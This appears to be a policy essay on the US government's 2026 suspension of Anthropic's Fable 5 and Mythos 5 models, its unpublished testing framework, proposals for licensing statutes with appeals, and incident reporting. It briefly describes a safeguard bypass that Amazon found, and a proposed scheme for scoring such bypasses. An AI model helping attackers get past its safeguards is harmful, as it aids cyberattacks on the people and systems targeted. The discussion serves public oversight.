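|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the June order | The company's agreement | Yes | A classified benchmark decides which models qualify, with no published standard for release |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A requirement for an export licence | No, unless a court set the letter aside | Officials' concern about a bypass |
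| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | A request | Apparently yes | Nothing that officials published |

"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to two companies in June and July. It describes American law less accurately, since no general rule forbids a developer to release a model without permission. If a company declined a request and released its model anyway, and Commerce did nothing, the system would prove to be voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason not to test this themselves.

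PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation. Biden's order had at least publicly specified which training runs companies had to report.

### The unpublished framework

The Trump administration describes its policy as cooperation. In his order, Trump promised to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" and to work closely with industry against new threats. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The America First Policy Institute's sympathetic account, *Under the Radar*, also defends the export controls. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use the models,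 and the institute thinks Americans' safety should come before a company's profits.

The White House finished its testing framework in August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, which applies to closed models and states that it does not restrict open models after their release. One person familiar with the talks said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Only participating companies could see the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

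On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter demanding answers, as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* recounts. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, but that doesn't justify hiding how long a review takes, who makes the decision or how a company can object to it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simple measure of computing power or ability, so developers know whether to expect a review.

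Conner imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but under the present arrangement the public would have no way of knowing if it did.

### A statute with standards and appeals

Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government is going to control whether models are available, Congress must set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner wants a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. In his June essay, published days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism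 and arbitrary decisions.

With a law like this, Commerce would have had to name the standard that Fable failed, and Anthropic could have asked a judge to check. Writing the standard would be hard, because the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four things:

- how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools;
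- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on ease of use, since it mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials could reasonably weigh these scores differently from Anthropic, but they would have to explain their reasoning.

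Appeals take time, and a government that believes a model is dangerous will want to act before a court hears the case. A short suspension followed by a quick hearing would solve most of this problem. Conner mentions two early bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that address some of these issues.

### Discretion as the danger

Opponents of licensing can cite the same 19 days as a warning. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, and its writer suspected that the administration cared less about the model than about its feud with Anthropic. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which officials deal with one company at a time and never spell out the rules. If officials act this way without a licensing law, a permanent one could make matters worse.

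This is a good argument for narrow powers and strong courts, but a weaker one for having no powers at all. Commerce acted under export rules that predated the June order, and cancelling the voluntary review would have left those rules in place. Someone who fears official discretion above all should therefore want Congress to pass a statute clarifying export law.

The James Madison Institute's alternative, voluntary testing, works when the developer accepts unfavorable results. Anthropic and the government had been testing Fable together for weeks before its launch, and they still had a dispute over a single bypass.

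### Earlier warning from a standing duty

Regular compulsory reports might have prepared the government better, but Trump ended the duty to report long before Mythos existed.

Suppose BIS had finished its rule and the rule was still in force in 2026. It would have covered Mythos only if the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Anthropic has not published how many it took. If the model passed that threshold, officials might have learned of the training run months before April and read the first test results before the announcement. They could have used that time to repair government systems and decide what would make them intervene.

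The reports would probably have done little to prevent the dispute in June. Officials already knew the model well by then. They learned of Amazon's bypass after the launch, and Anthropic's next quarterly notice would not have been due until 15 July. A duty to report serious incidents within days would have been more useful, if it covered bypasses as well as actual attacks. LawAI, a research group on AI and law, has called for mandatory incident reporting because it considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient.

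Reports would be most valuable for models that a company has not released. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the models used only inside leading companies were about two months ahead of those on sale. It cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and was not covered by the export controls, because Commerce's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also says the government has no view into Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that has never released a model. The institute proposes, among other things, that companies report on their best internal models every month or so. The proposal is striking from an institute so close to Trump, because Biden's order had also required companies to report on models they never released.

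### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The files from 2024 would show whether BIS officials had the time and knowledge to use what companies sent them. If officials compared the answers, asked hard questions and got a safeguard changed, then a reporting duty can work without a power to stop a release. Collecting reports for longer would not have helped if officials didn't read the survey responses.

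Records from Commerce and the National Security Agency would show when each first heard about Mythos. If they learned of it from Anthropic's announcement, or only shortly before, compulsory reports could have given them more time. If Anthropic had briefed them months earlier, lack of information was not the problem.

Independent researchers could repeat Amazon's experiment on Fable's original safeguards and on rival models. If they found that Fable gave attackers something new, that would support a power to suspend models quickly. If rival models helped attackers just as much, the case for published standards and appeals would be stronger, and officials would need to explain why they restricted only Anthropic.

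Evidence on favouritism will take longer to collect. It would require a list of every model the government reviewed, how long each review took, what officials asked for and what the company did. If there was no favouritism, similar models from friendly and unfriendly companies should have been treated similarly. Only the administration can make that comparison while the framework and the reviews remain secret.
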